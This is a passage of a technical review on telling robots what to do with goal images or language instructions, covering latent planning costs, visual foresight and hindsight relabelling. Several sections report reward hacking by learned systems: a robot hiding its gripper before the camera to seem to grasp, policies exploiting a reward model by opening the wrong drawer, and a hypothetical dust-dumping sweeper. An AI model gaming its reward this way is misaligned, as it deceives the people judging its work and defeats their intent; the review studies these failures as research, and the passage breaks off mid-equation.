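# Goal Images and Language Instructions as Ways to Tell a Robot What to Do

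## How a robot is told what to do

A goal specification is the input that indicates which outcome a robot's user wants. A machine that repeats one job on a production line hardly needs one, because its engineers wrote the goal into its program. A robot that can do many things with the same arm needs a new one for every task. Researchers mostly use either a goal image, which is a picture of the scene as it should look at the end of the task, or an instruction, which is a sentence in ordinary language. The two are not interchangeable, because each leaves different details open and some control methods can work from a picture but have no built-in way to work from a sentence.

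Suppose a table holds a mug, a plate and a sponge, and someone wants the mug on the plate. They could put the mug there themselves, photograph the table, put the mug back and give the robot the photograph. Or they could type "put the mug on the plate", which is less work. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (Cui, Niekum and colleagues, 2022) points out that a goal image often requires a person to do the task first, which defeats the purpose of having the robot. But the photograph also shows details that the sentence leaves out, such as which way the handle points and where the sponge lies.

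### What the user means and what the robot receives

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) formalized this situation in *Rearrangement* by proposing a standard task in which a robot or simulated agent must bring a physical environment into a specified state. $S$ is the set of all states the scene can be in, where a state lists the position and orientation of every object. The task begins in one state, $s_0$, and the user would be content with any state in a smaller set, $S^*$. For the mug, $S^*$ is infinite, including states where the mug is in the middle of the plate, a centimetre to the left, or turned so that its handle faces away. One convenient way to specify $S^*$ is with a list of predicates, which are true-or-false tests such as "the mug is on the plate". $S^*$ is then the set of states that pass every test.

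The robot has no access to $S^*$. It gets only

$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*),$$

where $\phi$ is a function that turns the starting state and the acceptable states into a description, and $g$ is that description. From then on the robot has $g$ and its own camera frames to go by. The description can be a set of coordinates, an image, a sentence or the list of predicates itself. Batra and colleagues also allow a more unusual kind, in which the robot spends time in the finished scene and must later restore it, like a household robot that knows the kitchen from before the party.

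The map $\phi$ loses information. One user may care only about the mug, while another also wants the sponge left exactly where it is. Their sets $S^*$ differ, yet both might provide the same photograph or type the same sentence. The robot can't tell from $g$ alone which user it is dealing with, so something else has to supply the missing information, usually the training data or the formula that scores success. The vaguer the request, the more information is missing. In the robotics chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues use the request "make breakfast", which implies fried eggs, toast and orange juice for one person and idlis with sambar and filter coffee for another.

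Unlike the robot, an experimenter usually has $S^*$ and can grade the result against it. Batra and colleagues recommend scoring the robot by the percentage of tests it passes on the relevant objects, provided it also passes a "do no harm" test on everything else in the scene. A robot that puts the mug on the plate but sweeps the sponge onto the floor would score zero. That seems right, even though the person who typed the instruction didn't mention the sponge.

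### Policies and planners

Given $g$, the most direct way to move the arm is with a goal-conditioned policy, a learned function that takes the current observation and the goal and outputs an action. The simplest way to train one is behavioural cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes as ordinary supervised learning. An expert performs the tasks, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the action the expert took in each state. Recordings without goal labels can also be used if the engineers treat a state the robot happened to reach as the goal it was pursuing (hindsight relabelling). At run time, the policy computes a movement directly from a camera frame and a goal, without searching.

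The drawback, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINO-WM*, is that such a policy can generalise only if it already has solutions to every task it will meet, and training for all of them in advance is infeasible. They prefer to learn how the world responds to actions and use that to work out the behaviour when the robot is given a task.

A world model is a learned model that estimates the probability of future observations given past observations and actions. Unlike a policy, which estimates the probability of actions given observations and a goal, it does not take the goal as an input. For this reason, *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) stresses that a world model is not by itself a policy or a controller, and needs some further mechanism to choose actions. A planner is one such mechanism. It tries out candidate action sequences in the world model,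 gives each predicted outcome a planning cost that measures how far it is from the goal, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. Because only the planning cost depends on the goal, a planner can take on a new goal without retraining, provided somebody can write down a cost for it.

### Measuring distance in a latent space

The pixel-by-pixel difference between a predicted image and the goal image is a poor measure of how close the robot is to its goal. A shadow moving across the table changes thousands of pixels but is irrelevant to the task, while a small mug on the wrong side of the plate matters but changes few. Many planners therefore first pass every image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into a set of feature vectors. The encoder is meant to place images of similar situations close together in the space of these vectors, called the latent space.

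Zhou and colleagues' system encodes images with DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of images and which stays fixed. DINOv2 divides a picture of 196 by 196 pixels into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The resulting 75,264 numbers are only modestly fewer than the picture's 115,248 colour values. The benefit is supposed to be that they reflect the layout and identity of things more than their exact shade. The world model predicts these numbers directly, so it never has to generate a picture.

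Distance is simple arithmetic. With $z$ for the features of a predicted outcome and $z_g$ for those of the goal image, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives the usual cost as a mean squared error,

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\|z - z_g\|^2}{ND},$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $D$ the count of numbers that describe each one. To get the top line, the planner subtracts every number in $z_g$ from its counterpart in $z$, squares the differences and adds them up. Every patch counts equally. On the mug table, the patches that show the sponge contribute to the cost in just the same way as the patches that show the mug.

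### One planning cycle

The robot must then find a good action sequence among an enormous number of possible ones. It commonly uses the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. This search usually runs inside model-predictive control, in which the robot plans a short sequence, executes only the first part, looks again and replans. Zhou and colleagues describe the full cycle, which for the mug would go as follows.

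1. The encoder converts the current camera frame into features $\hat z_0$ and the photograph of the mug on the plate into features $z_g$.
2. The planner draws $N$ action sequences, each $T$ steps long, from a Gaussian distribution.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the features after the first action, feeds that prediction back in to get the features after the second, and so on up to $\hat z_T$.
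4. The planner computes the cost of each sequence, $\|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2$.
5. It keeps the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost and resets the mean and covariance of the Gaussian to those of the survivors.
6. It draws $N$ new sequences from the updated Gaussian and repeats the scoring and selection for a fixed number of rounds.
7. The robot executes the first few actions of the result, the camera takes a new frame, and the whole cycle starts over.

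In the first round, nearly all the sampled sequences leave the mug where it was. A few happen to bring the gripper near it or nudge it towards the plate, and their predicted features are slightly closer to $z_g$. The next round samples around those few.

The search is crude, but it needs only the costs that come out of the world model, not their derivatives. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) notes that it treats the model as a black box. Zhou and colleagues also tried following the gradient of the cost, which did much worse. On a simulated maze, gradient descent reached the goal in 22% of trials, compared with 80% for the cross-entropy method. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, gradient descent succeeded in 28% of trials and the cross-entropy method in 86%.

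Those figures are for plans that the system carried out from start to finish without checking the camera again. Replanning along the way raised success from 80% to 98% in the maze, from 86% to 90% in block pushing, and from 74% to 96% in a third task that required finding the door between two rooms. Replanning helps because a world model's errors build up over a long prediction, and starting again from a new camera frame removes them.

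Planning takes time. Zhou and colleagues' system took 53 seconds to produce one plan on a single graphics processor, with 100 samples and 10 rounds. A policy does not need this kind of search, but it would have to acquire in training some of the flexibility that a planner gets by computing each time it acts.

### Where sentences come in

Language instructions have entered robotics largely through vision-language models, which are networks trained on very large collections of images and text to describe pictures or answer questions about them. To do that, they must connect a word like "mug" to the right object in the picture, which researchers call grounding. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a pretrained vision-language model that engineers have fine-tuned on robot recordings to output movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the name for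 systems that require both camera images and an instruction as input, and excludes those that only choose among ready-made skills. A VLA is a policy in the sense used above. It typically maps images and words straight to actions and does not have to predict what the scene will look like afterwards. Some recent VLAs also accept pictures of the goal. *π0.7* (2026), a general-purpose robot model, takes images of how the scene should look in the near future alongside its instructions, because a command like "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

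The latent planner described above, by contrast, can use a photograph directly as a goal, because the same encoder turns the photograph and the camera frame into vectors that the planner can subtract. A sentence has no pixels, so the encoder cannot produce a $z_g$ from it and the planner cannot compute the cost. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which uses photographs as goals for a real robot arm, leaves this problem open and calls for work that "aligns latent action-conditioned world models with language models".

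### Two meanings of "alignment"

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) defines representational alignment as the degree of agreement between the internal representations of two systems, biological or artificial. Researchers often test for it by checking whether both systems represent the same things as similar. In a robot, the two systems could be a network that encodes images and another that encodes text. If they are well aligned, the features of "the mug is on the plate" are closer to those of photographs of mugs on plates than to those of photographs of mugs beside plates.

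In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system does what people intend or value, which is different from representation alignment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and illustrates the difference with King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. A robot with flawless representation alignment could still fail to do what its user intends. It could match the sentence to the right photographs and put the mug on the plate, but knock the sponge off the table on the way.

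A robot's representation of its task limits which goals people can express in it. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of a robot told to sweep up dust. If its representation includes only the amount of dust collected, the best strategy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again, because the representation can't express a rule against adding dust to the floor. The paper concludes that a robot whose representation lacks what matters to the person may learn the wrong objective and then pursue it competently.

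Latent planners have the same weakness. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes, their search ranks candidates only by a cost, the latent distance to the goal. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found a correlation of 0.426 between latent and real distance in a simulated pair of rooms. Beyond about 120 units, the latent distance shrank as the real distance grew, so a planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. The problem lay in the cost, since the world model's predictions held up well for three times as many steps as the planner looked ahead.

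Giving the instruction in language does not prevent this. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training signal came from a reward model, a network that scores camera images of an attempt against the instruction. The policies were then tested on a real arm, with 120 trials per condition. Before this training, the robot opened the right drawer in 10.8% of trials and failed by opening a wrong one in 8.3%. Afterwards, it succeeded in 17.5% and opened a wrong drawer in 24.2%. When the same training instead used the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened, success reached 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures were 10.0%, so the fault lay in the reward model's scores and not in the training procedure. Most failed attempts accomplish little and score low, but the reward model scores opening the wrong drawer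 much as it scores real progress.

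## What a goal image specifies and what it leaves out

A photograph of the finished table gives the mug's position more exactly than most people would bother to put into words. It also records the sponge's position, the pose of the robot's arm and the light from the window, without indicating which of these details the user cares about. The user would accept any state in the set $S^*$, but the photograph shows only one of these states, and only the parts of it that faced the camera.

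A goal image can therefore over-specify a task by including details the user doesn't care about, and the same image can easily under-specify it by leaving open details the user does care about.

### What pictures do well

People can photograph a thing they have no word for, and a robot may be able to use the photograph even if the thing never appeared in its training data. *FoAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several policies trained on demonstrations on a simulated two-armed robot. When the blocks were recoloured after training, from green to purple and from blue to black, a policy that received only goal images succeeded in 45% of trials, while two policies that received only instructions never succeeded. The gap was smaller on a real arm, with a star fruit in place of the eggplant used in training, where goal images led to one success in ten trials and instructions to none.

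Pictures also specify position precisely. A photograph of a test tube in a rack shows which hole the tube belongs in and how it should stand. But a robot given a precise goal may still move imprecisely. When Liu and colleagues had a real arm insert tubes into one of four holes, the image-only policy succeeded in 8 of 40 trials and an instruction-only policy in 10.

The third advantage matters most for planners, which can subtract the features of a goal image directly from those of a camera frame. Over-specification causes problems in this same step, because the difference also includes details that are irrelevant to the task.

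### Details nobody asked for

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose an encoder describes the table by three features: the mug's position, the sponge's position and the brightness of the room. The planning cost is the sum of the features' absolute differences from their values in the photograph.

| Scene | Mug | Sponge | Brightness | Distance from the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal photograph | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
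| Present scene | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| After placing the mug correctly | 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| After pushing the sponge back | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

A planner with time for only one of the two acts will push the sponge and leave the mug where it is. Squaring the differences, as latent planners usually do, widens the gap to 20 against 8. A planner that looked further ahead could do both and bring the summed distance down to 2, but the user would still have to wait while the robot moved the sponge, which nobody had asked it to do. The remaining 2 comes from brightness, which doesn't affect the choice here because it adds the same amount to every option. It would matter only if the robot's actions changed the lighting, for example through the arm's shadow.

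The robot itself is often the biggest distraction in real feature spaces. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured this in Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They positioned the arm and the object separately to compare the penalties for two errors, a hand 5 cm out of place and an object off target by the task's success threshold. Across nine object tasks, the penalty for the hand error was between 2.6 and 14 times as large. Patches showing the robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance.

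Even with an exact simulator in place of its learned world model, the planner solved none of 72 episodes across six object tasks, so bad predictions don't explain the failures. It almost always succeeded at a task that only required reaching a point with the hand, and it closed a drawer every time, presumably because moving the hand to where the goal image shows it also pushes the drawer shut. A simple linear readout recovered the object's position from the features to within the success threshold, but the planner's cost function gave that information too little weight.

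A goal image may show something the robot cannot bring about. Ranking plans by their distance from the goal still always puts one plan first. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance with an estimate of how likely the goal is under each plan. When the goal image showed a banana in a bowl but there was no banana on the table, every plan scored too poorly to act on, and a real robot arm stayed still in all 10 trials.

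*Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) observes that people at home rarely want an object in one exact state. It proposes that a robot watch someone move a cup and then choose a different end position that still fits the task and is easier to reach. To do this, the robot needs a description of what may vary, which a photograph of the cup doesn't contain.

### Details the picture cannot show

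In Liu and colleagues' main example of under-specification, the robot has to put a bitter melon on a particular layer of a closed locker. The melon is visible in the first frame but not in the goal image, which looks the same whichever layer holds it.

More training would not help, because a policy that gets identical inputs for two tasks must behave identically in both. Its success rates on the two tasks can add up to at most 100%, so its average can't exceed 50% with two layers, or $1/k$ with $k$ equally frequent layers. Liu and colleagues give no score for the image-only policy in their real two-layer test because it couldn't reliably do what they intended.

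The same ambiguity arose in simulation without a locker. Two tasks, picking up the right yellow block and transferring it from one arm to the other, start from the same scene and end with the same image because the block leaves the camera's view in both. The image-only policy succeeded in 39% of the block tasks. A version that also received the instruction succeeded in 81%, which suggests that ambiguity caused much of the failure, rather than poor control of the arms.

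Batra and colleagues point out that, in general, if an object is outside the frame of the goal image, the image is consistent with any position outside the frame. They add that pictures may be a poor way to ask for one object to go inside another.

Sometimes the goal image shows something the robot can't currently see. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to find a kitchen fridge. Its world model predicts several possible futures, and the planner can give a bonus to actions whose outcome is uncertain, which encourages the robot to look around. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the bonus raised success from one episode in six to five in six. When the fridge was in plain view, success fell from 21 of 22 episodes to 19 of 22. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a goal image is of limited use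 to a robot that doesn't know where the goal is.

Other requirements are not visible in the final scene. A jar looks the same whether its lid is finger-tight or jammed. Tea looks the same whether the milk or the water went in first. A mug ends up on the same plate whether it travelled over an open laptop or around it. A planner can sometimes work out the order of steps when physical constraints determine it. Hu and colleagues gave their system three goal images, and in 9 of 10 scenes it ranked them in the order in which the arm could reach them. A planner has no such clue when the order is only the user's preference.

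A goal image also does not show the route to the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* computed a cost by comparing a goal image with rendered views of a ball at every legal position in two simulated environments. Far from the goal, the cost could be lower at a position that looked similar to the goal but was on the other side of a wall. Reaching the goal required going through a doorway, which could raise the cost before lowering it.

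A state that only looks right from the camera's viewpoint can also match a goal image taken by a single camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object and was rewarded by people choosing the better of two video clips. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem by helping people judge depth. In that case people judged the robot, but a formula that compares images from one viewpoint lacks the same information about depth.

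Hu and colleagues found that, on a real robot arm, the gripper hid the block from their fixed camera just as the fingers closed. The robot completed 3 of 10 pick-ups with that camera alone, 6 with only a wrist camera, and 9 with both.

### Who takes the photograph

Cui and colleagues object that someone may have to do the task in order to photograph its result. This objection applies most strongly to tasks that come up only once, since a robot that sets the same table every evening could reuse one photograph for years. But reuse makes over-specification worse. The sponge and chairs will have moved and the light will have changed since the photograph was taken, and each of these irrelevant differences adds to the error the robot tries to minimize.

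The photograph also has to match what the robot sees. In Hu and colleagues' system, an image goal consists of a frame from every camera and the pose of the arm, so a user can't create one by taking a snapshot on a phone.

Experiments tend to leave the work of making a goal image out of their results. For their simulated tests, Hu and colleagues took the goal from the last frame of a recording of a successful attempt. Liu and colleagues built a function into their simulator that produces goal images before a trial begins. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a goal image may contain information that nobody would have in actual use. Their own fridge example illustrates this, because somebody must already have found the fridge to photograph it from the right spot.

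Other images can replace a photograph of the finished scene. Cui and colleagues tried sketches and pictures from the internet, and Liu and colleagues used an image-editing model that makes a goal image from an instruction in about four seconds.

### Partial remedies

A second photograph, taken before the task, already helps. Cui and colleagues compare changes instead of scenes. If $\psi$ is the encoder, $G_0$ and $G_f$ are the user's before and after pictures, and $X_0$ and $X_t$ are the robot's first and current frames, they measure how similar

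$$\psi(X_t)-\psi(X_0) \quad\text{is to}\quad \psi(G_f)-\psi(G_0).$$

In the toy example, let the before picture be (3, 2, 3), so that the desired change is (2, 0, 0). Placing the mug changes the present scene by (2, 0, 0), which is at distance 0 from the desired change. Pushing the sponge changes it by (0, −4, 0), which is at distance 6, so the planner now correctly chooses to place the mug. The drawback is that the goal now specifies a movement rather than a final position. If the mug starts at 1 instead of 3, the same change takes it to 3, which is not near the plate.

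Several photographs of finished scenes can show what may vary. Hu and colleagues note that planners can weight each feature in the cost, with weights taken from demonstrations, and that such a cost treats the acceptable outcomes as a bell curve around one point. Suppose three photographs show the mug at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and the sponge at 2, 5 and 8. The sponge's positions are 30 times as spread out as the mug's, so if each feature's weight is one divided by its variance, the sponge gets 1/900 of the mug's weight. In *DisCo RL*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) build on a similar idea and train policies on distributions of goals, on the grounds that single goal states cannot capture every task someone might want. The user has more setting up to do, because they have to move the sponge between photographs. If it stays in the same place in all three, its position will look essential.

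Separate weights can't express a relation such as "the fork is to the right of the plate", where both objects may be anywhere, but a goal classifier can. The classifier is a network that estimates from a camera image whether the task is complete, and the planner or the training procedure uses its output in place of a distance. Getting enough examples to train it is difficult. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) used 500 successful states for a maze seen from above and 10,000 for a task in which the system set the torques of a robot's joints. Its results were comparable to those from a hand-written reward and better than those from a plain classifier trained to tell successes from states that a random policy reached. Random behaviour produces few near misses, so such a classifier is trained on few of the cases it must tell from successes once the robot improves.

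Two other systems need fewer examples but have other requirements. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) learns a new goal, such as the fork beside the plate, from a couple of images of success, but it must first train on data from many other tasks. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) starts from a modest number of successes and has the robot ask its user during training whether selected states count as successes. The user labels only a tiny fraction of the states but has to be available. A learned classifier may also have the same weakness as the reward model that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

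A robot can also learn the comparison without labels. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) trains a reward that reflects similarity in the things the agent can control. In the toy example, that would remove brightness from the cost but not the sponge, because the robot can control the sponge.

A mask marks the pixels or features that the planner should ignore, in this case the sponge's. With the sponge's position masked, placing the mug leaves a distance of 2 and pushing the sponge leaves 4. A person or a detector has to draw the mask for each task, and the masked distance doesn't penalize knocking the sponge onto the floor. Masks around whole objects can also be too coarse. *Gaze2Act* (2026) gives the example of a cup that a robot should hold in one place to hand it over and in another to pour from it. The object mask is the same in both cases, so the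 system uses a map of where the person is looking.

Object-level features take this further by describing a scene as a set of objects instead of a grid of patches. In principle, a large arm then no longer outweighs a small mug just by covering more of the picture. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a world model with this structure, improved success in all four families of robot-arm tasks it was tried on, especially rotating and placing. The approach depends on separating the objects correctly, and it doesn't by itself determine which of them matter.

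A user who knows the target coordinates doesn't need a goal image. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a module that converts a target pose into goal features for a planner that uses 3D point clouds. In a task with a cube, the target doesn't specify the arm's position, so the module fills it in from the current observation. Planning this way worked about as well as planning toward a complete observation of the goal. Without the current observation, success fell by up to 10 percentage points.

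Sakib and colleagues tried two remedies for the excessive weight that the cost gives the arm. The first was a cost trained to track progress, first of the hand toward the object and then of the object toward its target. It raised success on the six object tasks from zero to 68%, but only with the exact simulator. With the learned world model, success fell to nearly zero because the model's predictions were too vague about contact. The second remedy kept the flawed cost but replaced the final image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the same task. This solved 65 of 72 episodes, because over such a short stretch, copying the recorded arm also moves the object, which makes the extra detail about the arm useful. However, it requires a recorded solution. A more practical version picks nearby targets from the world model's own training data. It raised success on a block-pushing task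 with distant goals from 5% to 71%, but it needs data that covers the route.

The obvious remedy for an under-specified goal image is more pictures. Batra and colleagues suggest a video of the goal state from camera positions chosen to resolve the ambiguity. Hu and colleagues combined two partial goal images, each showing one of two objects in place. The robot achieved the full goal in 9 of 10 trials with both images, 4 with one image alone, and 5 with the other alone. But extra views can't show force or a preferred order, and the user has to take each one. Adding a few words is sometimes easier. In another of Hu and colleagues' tests, a close-up showed a cube in a cup without revealing which of two cups it was. Over 30 trials with similarly ambiguous pictures, the robot did what the user wanted 12 times from the image alone and 26 times when it also had a typed instruction.

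## How image-goal manipulation developed

A method that steers a robot toward a goal image has to estimate how far away the goal still is, and a method that learns also needs goals to practise on. Researchers have changed their approaches to both problems several times. To measure the distance, they first compared a few hand-picked image features, then whole images, then features that a network had learned. Later they trained networks to estimate whether the robot can get from one image to another. These stages overlapped, with some groups already comparing learned features while others still worked with pixels.

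### Visual servoing

Visual servoing moves a robot so as to shrink the difference between what its camera sees and what it should see. *V-JEPA 2* cites a 1979 paper by John Hill, on controlling a robot with a mobile camera, as an early example. An engineer picks features that are easy to find in an image, such as the corners of a box, and records where they appear when the robot is in the right place. If $s$ lists the current image coordinates of those corners and $s^*$ the desired ones, a standard rule for the camera's velocity is

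$$v = -\lambda L^{+}(s - s^*).$$

The matrix $L$ describes how each coordinate shifts when the camera moves in each direction. Its pseudo-inverse $L^{+}$ converts a desired shift in the image into a camera movement, and $\lambda$ sets the speed. The robot recomputes $v$ many times a second until the difference is close to zero. This method involves no learning, so it needs no training goals.

The rule depends on knowing $L$, and it works well when the robot's own joints move the camera or the thing in view. Pushing a mug is harder because the mug stays still until the finger touches it, then suddenly moves in a way that depends on friction and the point of contact. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, point out that standard visual servoing generally cannot handle this kind of task.

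### Video prediction and marked pixels

Finn and Levine replaced the matrix with a model learned from video. Ten robot arms made 50,000 random pushes in bins of 10 to 20 objects. A neural network then learned to predict future camera frames from the two latest frames, the gripper's pose and the commands sent to it. This training needed no goals, rewards or human labels because the network's predictions could be compared with the frames recorded next.

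The network does not draw each new frame from scratch. It outputs a flow map, which gives the probabilities that the content of each pixel will move to each of the nearby positions, and applies that map to the current frame. The same map can follow a single point. The user clicks on a pixel of the mug and on the place where that pixel should end up. The system starts with a probability of 1 at the clicked pixel and 0 everywhere else, and pushes this distribution through the predicted maps one step at a time:

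$$P_{t+1} = \hat F_t \odot P_t.$$

Suppose the map gives a probability of 0.7 that a push to the right moves the mug's pixel one place and 0.3 that the pixel stays where it is. After two such pushes, the pixel has moved two places with probability 0.49, one place with probability 0.42, and not at all with probability 0.09. If the user's target is two places to the right of the start, the plan scores 0.49.

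Finn and Levine used the cross-entropy method to search for the highest-scoring plan. Before the arm moved, the planner sampled 40 plans in each of four rounds and kept the best 10 each time. Once the arm was moving, there was time for only one round of 20. Each plan covered about 800 milliseconds, and the robot received a new command roughly every 200 milliseconds. Between commands, a separate tracking program located the marked pixel. To rotate an object, the user marked both of its ends and specified that they should move in opposite directions.

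The evaluation used objects that the robots had not met in training. On average, the marked pixels began 5.1 pixels from their targets, in images 64 pixels wide, and the learned system brought them to within 2.5 pixels. Moving the gripper toward the target with constant corrections brought them to within 3.2 pixels, and random movements to within 4.1. The learned system did modestly better than the simple rule of moving toward the target, but without the calibrated camera that the rule had.

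The tracking was fragile. When the arm passed in front of a can, the marked pixel ended up on the arm, and the planner chose actions to keep the arm, rather than the can, in place.

The user never supplied a goal image, which Finn and Levine present as an advantage. Several earlier systems had used goal images and measured progress in a compact feature space learned from images. According to Finn and Levine, researchers had demonstrated those systems only on simple synthetic images or without new objects.

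### Three forms of goal for one kind of model

Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, kept the combination of video prediction and search and compared ways of giving it a goal. They report that the obvious method, subtracting the goal image pixel by pixel from each predicted frame, commonly fails. The arm and its shadows dominate the error, so the planner matches the arm and leaves the object alone. Sakib and colleagues later found much the same problem in a modern feature space.

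Pixel error has another weakness, which a row of ten pixels can illustrate. A white mug covers two pixels, each with value 1, and the dark table pixels have value 0. In the goal image, the mug covers pixels 8 and 9.

| Pixels the mug covers now | Squared pixel error |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | 0 |

Moving the mug from the far end to the middle is progress, but the error doesn't change until the mug starts to overlap the place where it appears in the goal image. A planner that searches only a second ahead may never find a plan that scores better than doing nothing.

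The first alternative kept the marked pixel but changed the score. Ebert and colleagues replaced the probability of arriving exactly at the target with the expected distance to it, summed over all predicted steps. This sum falls as the object gets closer, even if the target is too far away to reach within the plan.

The second alternative added a goal image, in which the user also marked the object. A registration network, trained on the same unlabelled video, learned to find matching points in two frames. During a task, it located the object by matching the current frame to both the first frame and the goal image, giving more weight to the match that agreed better in colour. The goal image therefore helped the robot keep track of the object. The cost used only the marked points and did not subtract the goal image from a prediction, so a misplaced sponge elsewhere in the picture would not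 have mattered.

The gripper was disabled so that the robot had to push, and a task counted as a success if the object ended within about 7.5 cm of the goal. In 15 short tasks, which started 15 cm from the goal, the system succeeded 83% of the time with every method of updating the object's position. In 20 tasks that started 30 cm away, it succeeded 66% of the time with the registration network, 45% with an off-the-shelf tracker, and 20% with the video model's own earlier predictions. Over a longer push, losing track of the object lowers the success rate more than an imperfect prediction of the next second does.

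The third form of goal was the few-shot classifier described in the previous section, here given five pictures of success and used to evaluate predicted frames. On 20 tasks that required one object to be in a certain direction from another, it did substantially better than pixel distance or distance in the features of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The tasks favoured the classifier, since distance to a single picture can't express a relation between objects.

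Ebert and colleagues also tested a single video model on 10 pushing and grasping tasks and 6 cloth-folding tasks, all specified with marked pixels. The model ended close enough to the goal in 75% of trials, compared with 18.75% for a hand-written program that grasped at the marked point and carried the object to the target. Neither method corrected itself during a trial.

They had also partly fixed the problem of the arm hiding the object. A revised network could copy pixels from the first frame of a recording, so an object that vanished behind the arm could reappear in the prediction. In tasks that required pushing one object around another, the revised model brought the target object an average of 10.6 pixels closer to its goal, compared with 0.8 pixels for the older model. The object still had to be visible for most of the task, which ruled out putting something in a box and closing it.

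### Hindsight relabelling

The video models were trained without goals, which were used only during planning, but a goal-conditioned policy needs goals during training. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, training also requires a reward that indicates whether the robot reached the goal. If the robot is rewarded only for success, an untrained robot may never receive a reward.

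*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 after every action until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping almost never produces the right one. A standard algorithm learned the task only up to 13 bits.

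Their remedy was to store each attempt a second time, with a goal that the attempt had achieved. Suppose a robot is told to push a mug from position 1 to position 5. Its first two pushes move the mug to position 3, and its third misses. The second copy of this attempt has position 3 as its goal.

| Step | Mug before | Action | Mug after | Reward if the goal is 5 | Reward if the goal is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
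| 1 | 1 | push | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | push | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | push, but miss | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Every action looks equally useless under the original goal, but when the goal is changed to 3, the robot can learn from the same record that two pushes move a mug two places. The change is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the mug responds to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

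With relabelling, the agent solved rows of up to 50 bits. Relabelling also enabled an algorithm to learn to push, slide and lift objects with a simulated arm almost perfectly, when it could not learn any of these tasks without it. Substitute goals worked best when they came from four or eight random later moments in the same attempt, rather than from its end. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they added noise to its training observations, it succeeded in all five.

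Relabelling can only supply goals that the robot reaches, so an arm that never lifts the mug gets no recordings that end with the mug lifted. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the lifting episodes with the object already in the gripper, but they later found they could avoid this by placing some goals on the table.

They also tried replacing the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the distance between object and target. The policy then failed at every task, with or without relabelling. One reason they suggest is that such a reward penalizes clumsy early pushes, and they did see robots learn not to touch the object at all. This matters for image goals too, because even the true distance in space can be a poor guide for learning.

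The goals in these experiments were positions rather than images, and on the physical robot a separate network estimated the object's position from the camera. Relabelling suits images even better, because it needs a way to turn any state into a goal which that state satisfies. For positions, someone has to measure where the object is, whereas every camera frame is already a goal image for the moment it was taken. A recording of 100 actions has 101 frames and therefore 5,050 pairs of an earlier and a later frame, each with the recorded actions that led from one to the other. People therefore don't have to make goal images for training, though they still do for the tasks they later give the robot.

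Images lack a good test of success. Two photographs of the same scene are never identical, so only the frame that supplied the goal would pass an exact-match test.

### Imagined goals and learned features

In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) used a single network both to test whether the robot had reached a goal and to generate many of the goals. The network, a variational autoencoder, compresses an image into a short vector and learns to redraw the image from it. It also keeps the vectors close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw usually corresponds to a plausible scene. For most of their simulated tasks, they trained it on 10,000 images that the robot had gathered by moving at random.

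The robot then practised on its own. It drew a random vector $z_g$ as its goal, tried to reach it, and after each action received the reward

$$r = -\|z' - z_g\|,$$

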